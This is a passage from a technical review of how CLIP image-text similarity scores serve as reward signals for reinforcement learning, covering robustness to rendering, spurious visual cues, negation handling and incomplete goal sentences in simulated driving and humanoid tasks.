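where proj(s) is the point closest to s on the line through b and g. With α = 0 this is the ordinary cosine similarity, since ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2(s · g). With α = 1, only the picture's position along the line from baseline to goal affects the reward, and everything else in the picture drops out. Most values in between worked better than either extreme.

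The new textures in MountainCar made the scene more realistic, but they also made it look more like what the goal sentence described, a car at the peak of a mountain. Some of the improvement may have come from that closer match.

The main experiments used a simulated humanoid and eight poses, each described by one sentence, with no baseline sentence. For each pose, Rocamonde and colleagues took the agent with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs, and one of the researchers watched 100 recordings of it. A recording counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time. The success rate was 100 per cent for kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits, 64 per cent for hands on hips, and 0 per cent for both standing on one leg and crossing the arms. The researchers acknowledge that this procedure is basic and could be biased,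 though most of the results are too clear-cut for that to matter much.

These figures come from a simulation with more realistic colours and a better camera position. With the original colours and camera, kneeling succeeded only 36 per cent of the time. Changing the colours raised this to 91 per cent, and moving the camera as well raised it to 100 per cent. The task, the sentence and the body stayed the same, so this is good evidence that an unrealistic appearance can spoil a CLIP reward.

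The size of the CLIP model mattered even more. Three smaller models produced no successful kneeling at all, while the largest publicly available one produced 100 per cent. To see how the scores themselves changed, Rocamonde and colleagues compared them with human labels of which pictures showed kneeling. Their measure, the EPIC distance, comes in this case to

D = √((1 − r) / 2)

where r is the correlation between CLIP's scores and the labels. D is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 for no relationship. It improved steadily as the models grew, while the success rate jumped from 0 to 100 per cent between the two largest. A small improvement in the scores apparently made the difference between an agent that learned the task and one that didn't. If so, a moderate loss of quality in unfamiliar scenes could also be enough to make training fail.

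Rocamonde and colleagues attribute their failures to unrealistic rendering and to CLIP's limited spatial reasoning. They tested the first explanation by changing the textures, but the second is a conjecture. CLIP may not distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing because the poses look so similar. Standing on one leg may instead have failed because the simulated humanoid has round feet and perhaps can't balance. The robot-arm experiments by Mahmoudieh and colleagues give the spatial explanation some independent support, since CLIP recognised the blocks but not their relative positions.

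### Changes on the road

Two studies tested CLIP directly on driving images. *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets* (Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues, 2023) examines CLIP as a tool for labelling driving images, so that engineers can check whether a dataset covers the conditions in which a car is supposed to operate. Radford and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP weak on more complex tasks, including recognising German traffic signs and judging the distance to the nearest car. Both studies are about choosing labels, and none of the robustness studies above measured how the score for a sentence such as "the road is clear" changes when the same road is seen in different light, in different weather or from a different viewpoint, so most of the evidence that follows is indirect.

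CLIP probably recognises streets at night fairly well, because web collections presumably contain many photographs of them, but Tu and colleagues did not include darkness among the ten factors they analysed. Recognising night would not make the reward safe. If CLIP can label a picture as a night scene, its image vector must contain information about darkness, and that information may affect the driving score. VLM-RL's raw score stays the same only if the change that darkness makes to the image vector is unrelated to the difference between VLM-RL's two sentences.

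Suppose a street by day has similarities of 0.22 to the clear-road sentence and 0.24 to the collision sentence. The raw score is −0.010, which gives a target speed of 20 km/h if the maximum is 30 km/h. At night, the similarities for the same street fall to 0.20 and 0.23. Most of the change cancels out, but the raw score still falls to −0.015 and the target speed to 15 km/h.

A lower score in rain, snow or fog may be appropriate, since careful drivers slow down in those conditions, but nothing ties the size of the drop to the actual loss of grip or visibility. Fog can also hide the car ahead, in which case CLIP would be scoring a picture of an apparently empty road. None of the robustness studies measured the effects of these three conditions on road scenes. The closest result is from Tu and colleagues, who applied computer-generated faults such as motion blur and poor focus to ImageNet photographs.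 CLIP models with convolutional image encoders were more stable than those with vision transformers, which CLIP-RLDrive uses.

**Camera position.** The indirect evidence is stronger for this change. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* reports that OpenAI's CLIP scored 63.4 per cent on ImageNet's test photographs and 44.1 per cent on ObjectNet, which has unusual viewpoints, rotations and backgrounds. ObjectNet changes all three together, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of viewpoint, but the weakness with poses and partly visible objects that Tu and colleagues found also suggests that viewpoint matters. A camera on a truck shows cars from higher up than one on a small car, and in dense traffic most vehicles are partly hidden. Moving the camera can also help, as it did slightly in the kneeling task, where the new position gave a better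 view of the body. None of these experiments moved a camera on a vehicle and compared the driving scores.

CLIP's weak result on German traffic signs suggests that its general knowledge of streets doesn't extend to every detail that matters to a driver. The result doesn't show how CLIP's scores would change when a car enters another country, because Radford and colleagues weren't comparing countries. The ImageNet companion sets don't sort their pictures by country either. Results from Nguyen and colleagues suggest that coverage depends on which websites supplied the pretraining images, and that adding pictures from other sources doesn't necessarily help. Signs may matter little to current reward designs, since neither VLM-RL's pair of sentences nor LORD's collision sentence mentions them.

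A rare object, such as a mattress or a loose horse, may appear on the road in a scene that otherwise looks ordinary. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* found that CLIP correctly classified 35 per cent of sketches with no close counterpart in its pretraining images, compared with up to 69 per cent of those with duplicates. Unusual sketches may also be harder to classify in themselves, which may explain some of the gap. Even if CLIP recognises the mattress, the driving score may not fall, because a mattress on the road isn't a collision between two cars. None of the studies measured how much such objects change a driving score.

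**Simulator rendering** is the change with the best evidence, which comes from the plain and textured versions of MountainCar and the humanoid. CARLA's camera pictures are much closer to photographs than both plain versions are. Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted high-quality computer renderings as natural images if they kept fine textures, and good CARLA pictures might well qualify. The drop in success from 91 to 36 per cent in the kneeling task therefore shouldn't be taken as an estimate for CARLA. It is more relevant to the coloured rectangles of Highway-env, which Ye and colleagues replaced.

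**Colour-coded bird's-eye views** have the flat textures that define a rendition. At least 7.9 per cent of the web collection that Mayilvahanan and colleagues analysed consisted of renditions, so flat colours are familiar to CLIP. But their tests used drawings of objects such as animals and tools, not road junctions seen from above. The meaning of the colours is also arbitrary, and CLIP would not learn from captions about traffic that one shade is a vehicle and another a lane. The accuracy on ordinary renditions, around 40 per cent in the table above, therefore can't be assumed to hold for these drawings. A direct test would score the same traffic situations once as camera pictures and once as flat drawings, and compare the rankings.

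### Why choosing the right label is not enough

CLIP classifies a picture by scoring each label and choosing the one with the highest score (*PerceptionCLIP*, 2023). If fog lowers every label's score by the same amount, the classification doesn't change. A reward instead keeps the sentences fixed and compares different pictures. Successive frames of a drive look almost the same, and training requires the slightly safer frame to score slightly higher.

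The invented numbers below show how much the two requirements can differ. One car follows another at a wide or narrow gap, by day or by night. The reward is the image's similarity to a sentence describing a clear road minus its similarity to a sentence describing a collision.

| Picture | Clear road | Collision | Winning label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, wide gap | 0.240 | 0.200 | Clear road | 0.040 |
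| Day, narrow gap | 0.230 | 0.210 | Clear road | 0.020 |
| Night, wide gap | 0.220 | 0.205 | Clear road | 0.015 |
| Night, narrow gap | 0.225 | 0.205 | Clear road | 0.020 |

No collision has happened in any of the pictures, so the highest-scoring label is always correct and accuracy is 100 per cent. But the reward is higher for the wide gap by day and for the narrow gap at night, so an agent that trains at night would learn to follow too closely. The night scores are also lower overall, but this matters less in this example because the agent can't raise its reward by changing the time of day.

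A score can also work as a reward even if it classifies scenes poorly. Within VLM-RL's scoring band, for example, a classifier would label even safe scenes as collisions.

This problem appeared in an experiment with MountainCar. In the plain version, the score was highest at about the right place, so CLIP might have passed a test that checked only which image scored highest. But the agent couldn't learn, because it needed the score to rise as the car climbed.

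CLIP has difficulty making fine distinctions between similar pictures, even when it only has to label them. *Vision-Language Models can Identify Distracted Driver Behavior from Naturalistic Videos* (2023) tested it on images of people at the wheel, which differ mainly in what the driver is doing. Zero-shot CLIP was right 48 to 67 per cent of the time across four datasets, while a version trained on single frames from these datasets was right 57 to 89 per cent of the time. The images show drivers rather than roads, but the large gains on three of the four datasets suggest that CLIP's image vectors can contain details that a plain comparison with a sentence misses.

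The three driving designs depend on these small differences to different degrees. CLIP-RLDrive uses CLIP as a classifier to pick one of three actions, so a change that affects all three sentences equally alters the size of the bonus but not the suggested action. In LORD, a uniform shift in the scores has little effect because most of the reward comes from surviving another step. VLM-RL is the most sensitive because it converts the score directly into a target speed. Within its band, a shift of 0.003 in the raw score moves the target by a tenth of the maximum speed.

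## Which visual cues can stand in for safe driving

CLIP can learn to use any visual feature that helps match an image to its caption, so a driving score based on CLIP can respond to things that the goal sentence doesn't mention.

### How contrastive training produces spurious cues

Suppose that 2 per cent of street photographs on the web have captions about a car crash, and that a vehicle with flashing emergency lights appears in 60 per cent of these but only 1 per cent of the rest. With these invented figures, a photograph with flashing lights has about a 55 per cent chance of having a crash caption, compared with less than 1 per cent for one without. An image encoder that detects the lights will therefore find the right caption more often, so training strengthens the link between flashing lights and crash captions. An ambulance waiting at the kerb with its lights on then also scores higher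 for "crash". Only pictures of flashing lights with other captions can weaken the link, and these may be rare.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, prove a result of this kind for a simplified version of CLIP. Each image and its caption share two features, one genuine and one spurious. The genuine feature indicates which of two classes the picture belongs to, with some random noise. The spurious one indicates the same class with probability p and the opposite class otherwise. Both encoders are linear, and training lowers the average of

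s(image, wrong caption) − s(image, right caption)

where s is the similarity, plus a penalty on large weights.

If the spurious feature is strong, less noisy than the genuine one and almost always correct in training, the error rate on pictures where it is wrong is at least about 1 − Φ(κ), with

κ = (σ_g² + 2 − 2μp) / √((1 + σ_g²)²σ_g² + (2μp − 1)²σ_s²)

Here μ is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the genuine one, σ_g and σ_s are the noise in the genuine and spurious features, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With μ = 2, σ_g = 1, σ_s = 0.5 and p very close to 1, κ is −0.4, and the model gets at least 66 per cent of these exceptional pictures wrong. For pictures where the cue is correct, the matching bound is at least 98 per cent accuracy, so a test on ordinary pictures would hardly reveal the problem. The real CLIP is far more complex, so the proof shows only that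 the training objective doesn't rule out dependence on spurious cues, not how strongly CLIP depends on any particular one.

Wang and colleagues also ran experiments with artificial cues. They fine-tuned CLIP on nine kinds of object, each shown against its own background colour in 80 per cent of the training pictures. When the colours no longer matched the objects, CLIP's contrastive objective gave no meaningful advantage over ordinary training with class labels. Naming the background colour in the caption didn't help either.

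A further test with idealised captions varied how reliable each feature was. When the genuine feature matched the class 90 per cent of the time and the spurious one 75 per cent, contrastive training still reached 82 per cent accuracy on two classes after the spurious feature was reversed. When the reliabilities were swapped, accuracy fell to 16 per cent. Ordinary training gave almost the same results, at 80 and 17 per cent. Both methods mostly used the more reliable feature, even when it was the spurious one.

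### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal, the collection of 45 kinds of animal that *SwordBench* describes, to find spurious cues in existing CLIP models. They took photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran a small CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the "hard" group.

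This small model recognised 97.6 per cent of polar bears on snow and 70.9 per cent of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8 per cent against the sky to 41.8 per cent in trees. Other CLIP models, including models trained on different data, had also learned many of these associations.

Pretraining data probably explains much of this. Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a larger web collection in the same series as LAION-2B, for each animal's name and counted the backgrounds in the 100 closest pictures. For polar bears, they counted 17 pictures with snow and one with grass. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals in their published counts. The Arctic fox was one of the exceptions, with 23 pictures on snow and 26 on grass.

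Surprisingly, classifiers trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than CLIP on the hard backgrounds. But a CLIP model had chosen the photographs, so Wang and colleagues repeated the selection with an ImageNet classifier. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost between easy and hard backgrounds. Names such as ViT-B/32 refer to image encoder sizes, from smaller to larger.

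| Model | Photographs selected with CLIP | Photographs selected with an ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 24.2 | 19.7 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/32 | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| ImageNet ViT-L/16 | 11.1 | 19.6 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 10.6 | 12.4 |

When ImageNet models are used to select the cues, CLIP's performance drops less than that of an ImageNet model of similar size. Each kind of model does worse on the cues that its own kind helped to find, so we can't conclude from this comparison that either is more robust in general. This fits the mixed results that Tu and colleagues found across visual factors. A driving test set built around another network's mistakes could therefore miss the cues that matter to CLIP.

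Larger CLIP models lost less accuracy on the hard backgrounds. Training on more data made little difference to the ViT-B/16 encoder, whose accuracy fell by 20.9 points after training on 400 million pairs and 20.0 after training on LAION-2B. Careful filtering helped more. ViT-L/14 lost 16.0 points when trained on LAION-2B and 9.4 when trained on the filtered DataComp dataset.

### How much of the drop comes from the background

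A fall in accuracy on hard pictures doesn't prove that the background caused it, because photographs of animals in trees may also show different poses. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, look for the cause inside each picture. Their method groups similar patches of the image into regions, blocks CLIP's access to one region at a time and measures how much the similarity drops:

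importance of region k = sim(image, label) − sim(image without region k, label)

They then check whether the important regions lie mainly on the animal or on the background. On CounterAnimal, the ViT-B/16 model misclassified 32.1 per cent of the easy pictures and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones. The background caused only 6.2 per cent of the errors in the easy group and 7.3 per cent in the hard group, or about 2.0 and 3.4 per cent of the pictures in each group. By this count, the background accounts for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Confusion between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, was much more common.

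This seriously challenges the usual reading of CounterAnimal, but the method probably undercounts one effect of backgrounds. Suppose snow normally raises the score for "polar bear". When a polar bear is on grass, that support is missing, and CLIP may predict "brown bear" because of the animal's shape. The important region for "brown bear" would then be the animal, so the method would not count the error as background-driven, even though snow would have prevented it.

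*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* supports this challenge with results for two large CLIP models. Even with a method designed to separate the animal from its surroundings, the gap between common and uncommon backgrounds stayed at around 10 points for one model and 6 for the other. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* provides better evidence for a background effect by comparing the same birds on different backgrounds. Besides the drop for waterbirds described earlier, CLIP's accuracy on land birds fell from 99.1 per cent against land to 90.5 per cent against water.

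Agarwal and colleagues then used an image-editing model to build a test collection of objects from 33 classes in 20 different settings. Accuracy was about 24 points lower on average than on the original photographs, although some classes showed almost no drop and others fell by more than 50 points. Flaws in the edited pictures may explain part of the drop. Making the objects smaller reduced accuracy further and increased the influence of the background. For the largest model trained on LAION-2B, accuracy fell from 61.6 to 33.5 per cent, and the share of errors driven by the background rose from 17.8 to 32.7 per cent.

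The most important object on the road is often far away, so it looks small in the image. With a 90-degree camera and an image 224 pixels wide, a car 1.8 metres wide appears about 20 pixels wide at 10 metres and 4 pixels wide at 50 metres. Sky, buildings and road surface fill most of the picture. If the result for small objects also holds in traffic, these surroundings could influence the score most when the car ahead is still far enough away for gentle braking.

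### Objects that usually appear together

CLIP can also score an image as if it contained a missing object when the things that usually appear with that object are present. Kim, Koepke and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, removed objects from photographs, filled the gaps with computer-generated background and used CLIP to find the best caption in a large collection. After they removed a frisbee from a picture of dogs, CLIP chose "Two dogs sharing a frisbee in their mouth in the snow".

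Kim and colleagues counted a caption as correct if it named at least one object still in the picture and didn't mention the removed one. CLIP's first choice passed this test for 58.6 per cent of edited pictures from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with human-written captions. The other 41.4 per cent doesn't measure only how often CLIP chose a caption with the removed object, since a caption also failed if it named none of the remaining ones. CLIP also had to choose from existing captions, and some edited pictures may have had no good match. The researchers reduced this problem by adding captions from the training and validation sets to the options.

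Fine-tuning CLIP on MS-COCO alone raised the score only to 59.8 per cent. Adding about 45,000 edited pictures, whose captions no longer mentioned the removed objects, raised it to 70.1 per cent and left performance on ordinary pictures almost unchanged. The improvement suggests that the usual combinations of objects in the training data caused many of the errors. On a second collection, Flickr30k, the same addition improved the score by only about one point.

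A sentence describing a collision could cause the same kind of mistake. A street with a police car, traffic cones and people standing on the pavement may look much like a crash photograph with the damaged cars removed. The retrieval results make it plausible that CLIP would still give such a scene a high collision score, but Kim and colleagues didn't test road accidents.

### Looking inside CLIP's scores

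The studies above start from a cue the researchers already had in mind. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, search for unexpected cues by splitting CLIP's scores into contributions from internal components. They train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild CLIP's internal description of each image as a sum of at most 64 patterns from a set of 30,000. Some patterns correspond to recognisable things, such as clip art or car logos. Many are hard to interpret, but those with the strongest activations tend to be clearer.

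The contribution of component j to a similarity score is approximately

R_j = a_j × ∂sim/∂a_j

where a_j is how strongly the component is active and ∂sim/∂a_j is how fast the score changes with it. This estimates how much the score would drop if the component were switched off. The researchers checked the estimates by switching off the highest-ranked components, which lowered the score much faster than switching off random ones.

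To find errors, they first measured each component's usual contribution on pictures that really belonged to a class. They then looked at other pictures that scored highly for the class name, and flagged any component whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its usual level. Finally, they inspected the flagged cases by hand and sorted them into four groups:

- 76 involved ambiguous words, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine.
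- 78 involved compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat".
- 21 involved writing in the image.
- 57 involved spurious visual correlations.

For this last group, Dreyer and colleagues also used 50 misleading features that earlier researchers had found in ImageNet. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 57 include these 50.

The paper measures how serious these errors are with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen picture of the right class scores higher than a randomly chosen misleading one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Like a reward, the AUROC compares pictures against a fixed sentence. The paper shows the absolute values only in plots, but it gives figures for how much they changed with better wording. The table lists these changes with their standard errors.

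| Type of error | Adding phrases such as "an image of" | Using a longer class name | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | +0.020 ± 0.032 | +0.135 ± 0.028 | +0.151 ± 0.028 |
| Compound nouns | −0.001 ± 0.022 | +0.060 ± 0.020 | +0.055 ± 0.021 |
| Writing in the image | +0.063 ± 0.033 | +0.068 ± 0.038 | +0.117 ± 0.033 |
| Spurious visual correlations | −0.002 ± 0.011 | −0.001 ± 0.011 | −0.005 ± 0.012 |

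More precise wording helped with ambiguous words and writing, but it had no measurable effect on spurious visual correlations. This makes sense because a longer name clarifies the intended meaning but doesn't remove a misleading object from the picture. A reward model with a more carefully written driving goal may therefore still respond to the wrong cues.

Larger CLIP models were generally better at separating the right pictures from misleading ones, but the problems remained. Dreyer and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on CLIP's image vectors, using labelled images instead of a written label. These classifiers handled ambiguous words and writing in images better than CLIP with a written label, but were more easily misled by spurious visual correlations, which suggests that a small set of labelled images can add misleading cues of its own.

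A medical example shows how strong such a cue can be. Researchers trained a classifier to tell melanomas from other skin lesions, using image vectors from a version of CLIP for skin images. Making the pictures redder lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent and raised it on other lesions from 68.1 to 82.8 per cent. The classifier had learned to treat a red tint as a sign that a lesion was not a melanoma. When the researchers randomly varied the strength of the "red" direction in the vectors during training, the drop on melanomas shrank from 20.6 to 5.1 percentage points. A driving reward fitted to a few hundred labelled scenes could learn to rely on a colour in much the same way.

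### Writing in the scene

CLIP can respond to words in an image as well as to objects. Some of the components that Dreyer and colleagues found respond to image captions, watermarks and the letter O or digit 0. They suggest that longer prompts reduce the influence of writing because a short text in the picture then matches a smaller part of the prompt. The size of this benefit is uncertain because there were only 21 cases.

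Writing in the camera's view could affect the reward. An electronic sign that reads "ACCIDENT AHEAD" could lower it by raising the image's similarity to a sentence describing a collision. Slowing down would be sensible there, but the effect would end when the sign left the picture, perhaps well before the car reached the accident. A billboard for accident insurance or the lettering on a tow truck might lower the reward for no good reason. People could also deliberately place misleading writing in view.

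VLM-RL's two prompts are eight and ten words long, so if the explanation about prompt length is right, a single word on a sign should affect them less than it would affect a one-word label. The top-down images in LORD and CLIP-RLDrive probably contain little or no text. The risk of text misleading the reward is greatest for systems that score camera images, especially outside a simulator. A simple check is to replace the words on a sign with scrambled letters of the same size and colour and see whether the driving score changes.

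### Candidate cues for the VLM-RL sentences

VLM-RL compares each image with "the road is clear with no car accidents" and "two cars have collided with each other on the road". Because it subtracts one similarity from the other, a visual cue affects the reward only if it changes the two similarities by different amounts.

The number of vehicles in view could easily stand in for how safe the driving is. The collision sentence mentions two cars, while pictures of clear roads probably show few or none. More traffic often calls for more care, so this cue could work well in many scenes. It would mislead on a road with a long row of parked cars behind a barrier, because those cars pose no threat.

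Damaged cars appear in many crash photographs, and emergency lights probably do too. But a police car may be parked outside a station, and a damaged car may be on a tow truck, with no crash nearby. Two cars parked close together can also look very similar to two cars that have just touched. In LORD's redrawn simulator, Ye and colleagues found that the CLIP reward tended to fall when the car in front was close. That was reasonable in moving traffic, but the same response would lower the score beside an ordinary row of parked cars.

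Open sky could raise the score because photographs of empty roads often show a wide horizon, and because "clear" can also describe cloudless weather. Dreyer and colleagues found similarly ambiguous words. If so, a narrow street between tall buildings would score lower than a country road with the same traffic.

The effect of wet asphalt on the score is harder to predict. Crash photographs may show wet roads more often than other road pictures, but attractive photographs of empty streets also show reflections after rain. A lower score would clearly be an error if the road only looked wet and the tyres gripped as well as before.

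The colours in bird's-eye-view images could be cues. CLIP might have learned from web images to associate red with warnings, even if the drawing uses red for a harmless class of object. LORD's collision sentence mentions a white car and a blue car, so repainting the cars could change its score directly. However, Tu and colleagues found that CLIP tends to rely on shape when it classifies objects. If this also holds for drawings of roads, the layout may matter more than the colours.

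None of the studies discussed here measured these effects with VLM-RL's sentences, so the table separates the conjecture from the nearest measured result. Each test changes the cue but keeps the actual danger the same.

| Candidate cue | Status | Observation that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of vehicles | Conjectured | Adding parked cars behind a barrier lowers the score |
| Emergency lights | Conjectured; Kim and colleagues measured errors from missing companion objects in everyday photographs | Switching on the lights of a parked police car lowers the score |
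| Damaged cars | Conjectured | Replacing an intact car on a tow truck with a damaged one lowers the score |
| Closely parked cars | Conjectured for parked cars; Ye and colleagues measured lower rewards at short distances in moving traffic | Moving two parked cars closer together, without contact, lowers the score |
| Open sky | Conjectured; several studies measured background effects in object recognition | Replacing distant buildings with sky raises the score |
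| Wet asphalt | Conjectured, direction unknown | Adding reflections without changing the road's grip changes the score |
| Colours in bird's-eye views | Conjectured; Dreyer and colleagues measured a colour effect in skin images | Swapping the colours of two object classes changes which of two traffic situations scores higher |

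## What the wording of the goal leaves out

A driving score can be wrong because of the goal sentence as well as the picture. CLIP may encode the sentence incorrectly, or the sentence may omit something that matters on the road. VLM-RL's sentence for the desired state, "the road is clear with no car accidents", could have both problems, because it depends on the word "no" and mentions only one kind of accident.

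### How CLIP handles "no"

People seldom write captions about what a picture doesn't show. According to *Not Just What's There* (2026), at most 0.7 per cent of pretraining captions contain a negation. CLIP also learns little from the captions that do, according to Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, because a training batch that includes "a dog not on the grass" rarely also includes "a dog on the grass". CLIP can therefore pick the right caption while ignoring "not".

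Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, measured the result with NegBench, a collection of about 79,000 test examples. In one part, the model picks the correct description of a picture from four options. Each option states that an object is present, that an object is absent, or both. Most CLIP models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the best scored 39 per cent. On one set of photographs, OpenAI's CLIP was right 82 per cent of the time when the correct option stated what was present, but only 3 per cent when it stated what was absent.

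Since 3 per cent is far below guessing, CLIP must be making a systematic error. Suppose a picture shows a dog and no cat. The correct option is "This image does not include a cat", but the models often chose options like "This image does not include a dog". We would expect this if the word "dog" raises an option's similarity to the picture and "not" does little to lower it. By the same logic, a crash in a picture could raise the picture's similarity to "no car accidents".

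Larger models did no better, at least up to 632 million parameters, and neither did SigLIP. VLM-RL's version of CLIP has more than a billion parameters, which is above the range Alhamoud and colleagues tested.

The retrieval part of NegBench is closer to how a CLIP-based reward works, because it ranks pictures against a fixed sentence. When a negation was added to captions of everyday photographs, OpenAI's CLIP ranked the right picture in the top five less often, by 6.8 percentage points. The researchers also generated pairs of similar pictures, only one of which contained a certain object. On these, the drop was 18.0 points even for ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained specifically on negation.

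Sammani and colleagues object that such tests count only one picture as correct when several may fit the sentence. They asked a larger vision-language model whether CLIP's first choice fitted the rest of the sentence and whether the excluded object was absent. On NegBench's searches, 47.2 per cent of first choices fitted the rest of the sentence and 40.3 per cent passed both checks, so about 85 per cent of the pictures that fitted also lacked the excluded object. CLIP could often pass the second check by luck, because most pictures lack any given object, so this result may not be as much better than the multiple-choice result as it looks.

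CLIP's text encoder retains information about negation. Sammani and colleagues trained a simple classifier on one of the encoder's intermediate layers, and it distinguished ordinary captions from negated ones at least 99 per cent of the time. Quantmeyer (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, had already located parts of the encoder that process negation. However, the final similarity score seems to reflect this information poorly.

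### Word order and relations

CLIP also tends to treat a sentence as a *bag of words*, relying much more on which words are present than on how they fit together. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) credits this finding to the work on NegCLIP, a version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced in 2022. NegCLIP was trained partly on pairs of captions that use the same words to describe different scenes, such as "a child kissing an old person" and "an old person kissing a child".

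In the tests by Sammani and colleagues on NegBench, 53.1 per cent of NegCLIP's first choices matched the rest of the sentence and lacked the excluded object, compared with 40.3 per cent of CLIP's. But among the pictures that matched the rest of the sentence, the share without the excluded object was almost the same for both models (86 and 85 per cent). NegCLIP's advantage therefore came from matching the rest of the sentence better. With short search phrases, this advantage almost disappeared (46.0 against 44.9 per cent).

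A driving goal can depend on the relations between its words. "A car gives way to a cyclist" and "a cyclist gives way to a car" contain the same words, but only the first describes a careful driver. VLM-RL's collision sentence is less affected, because swapping the two cars wouldn't change its meaning. But "two cars have passed each other on the road" differs from it mainly in the verb. If CLIP gives more weight to "two cars" and "road" than to the verb, ordinary oncoming traffic could score much like a crash.

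### When both sentences respond to an accident

VLM-RL's raw score is half the difference between the two similarities. If a crash changes them by Δp for the clear-road sentence and Δn for the collision sentence, the score changes by

Δc = (Δp − Δn) / 2

If CLIP handled the negation in "no car accidents" correctly, Δp would be negative and add to the drop in the score, but if it mostly responds to "car accidents", Δp could be positive and cancel part of the drop. The invented examples below start from a raw score of 0, the top of VLM-RL's band, with a maximum speed of 30 km/h.

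| Δp, clear-road sentence | Δn, collision sentence | Change in raw score | New target speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | +0.04 | −0.03 | 0 km/h |
| 0 | +0.04 | −0.02 | 10 km/h |
| +0.02 | +0.04 | −0.01 | 20 km/h |
| +0.04 | +0.04 | 0 | 30 km/h |

The score still falls as long as the image's similarity to the collision sentence rises more, but the fall may be too small to make the car stop.

In the DriveVLM-RL paper, Huang and colleagues claim to prove that a pair of sentences always discriminates better than a single one, but their proof only shows that it can. They consider two pictures that match the wanted sentence equally well but differ in how well they match the unwanted one. The pair gives these pictures different scores, while the wanted sentence alone gives them the same score. The opposite case is just as possible. If a crash raises both similarities by the same amount, the difference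 between them doesn't change, even though either sentence alone would register the crash.

The VLM-RL paper records three failures that give some idea of what happens in practice. In one, as the car approached a rear-end collision, the clear-road similarity fell and the collision similarity rose, as Huang and colleagues intended. The word "clear" may have had more effect than any misreading of "no". In another, a side collision, the clear-road similarity hardly fell, and the drop in the score came almost entirely from the collision sentence. Partial cancellation would produce this pattern, but the clear-road sentence may instead be insensitive to side impacts.

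Scoring the same recordings with "the road is clear", "the road is clear with no car accidents" and "the road is clear with car accidents" would help distinguish between these explanations. If the last two gave nearly the same curve, the word "no" would have little effect on the score. Huang and colleagues haven't published this comparison, and they kept both sentences unchanged throughout the DriveVLM-RL experiments.

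### Dangers that neither sentence mentions

In the third recording, the car left the road. Both similarities fell, so the score barely changed. Huang and colleagues explain that their sentences are mainly about collisions and don't mention leaving the road. Both sentences also contain the word "road", which may have contributed, since a picture with less road should match both of them less well.

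This is an *incomplete goal*, where the score misses a danger because the sentence doesn't describe it. With a spurious cue, the score responds to something that isn't dangerous, such as a parked police car. Adding a missing danger to the sentence may help with an incomplete goal, but Dreyer and colleagues found that more precise wording had no measurable effect on spurious visual correlations. Misreading "no" is a separate problem, because CLIP fails to use a sentence that is adequate.

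VLM-RL has some protection against the car leaving the road, because its reward includes a factor for lane position and an episode ends once the car is more than 3 metres from the centre line. The reward has no similar factor for pedestrians and cyclists. The collision sentence mentions only cars, and "the road is clear" covers a person in the lane only if CLIP associates "clear" with the absence of people as well as vehicles.

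### What a single picture can't show

As with LORD, a single picture doesn't show movement. VLM-RL's formula includes the car's own speed, but not how fast anyone else is moving. Suppose a pedestrian is one metre from the kerb. A single picture can look nearly the same whether she is waiting for a bus or walking towards the road at 1.5 metres per second. If she is walking, she will reach the road in about 0.7 seconds, during which a car at 20 km/h travels almost 4 metres.

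A camera picture may contain hints about what a pedestrian intends to do, such as her stride or where she is looking. A flat-coloured bird's-eye view removes most of them. In the DriveVLM-RL paper, Huang and colleagues describe VLM-RL as working from single bird's-eye views, and argue that it therefore can't recognise a pedestrian stepping off a kerb or a motorcyclist about to cut in.

In DriveVLM-RL, a larger vision-language model processes several recent camera frames and chooses a matching description, such as "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead", but CLIP compares that description with only the latest frame. The policy also receives just one bird's-eye view at a time. It can learn to slow down near pedestrians in general, but it can't distinguish a walking one from a standing one if the two views look the same. Huang and colleagues report no runs with different numbers of frames,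 so the benefit of the extra frames is unknown.

### Training without collision penalties

Huang and colleagues tested whether a policy could learn to avoid collisions without a penalty for them. They retrained VLM-RL, DriveVLM-RL and ChatScene-PPO in CARLA's Town 2, among 20 cars, 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles. ChatScene-PPO uses a hand-written reward for smooth driving. Hitting another vehicle ended the episode, but hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist did not.

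The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs. "Vulnerable road users" are pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

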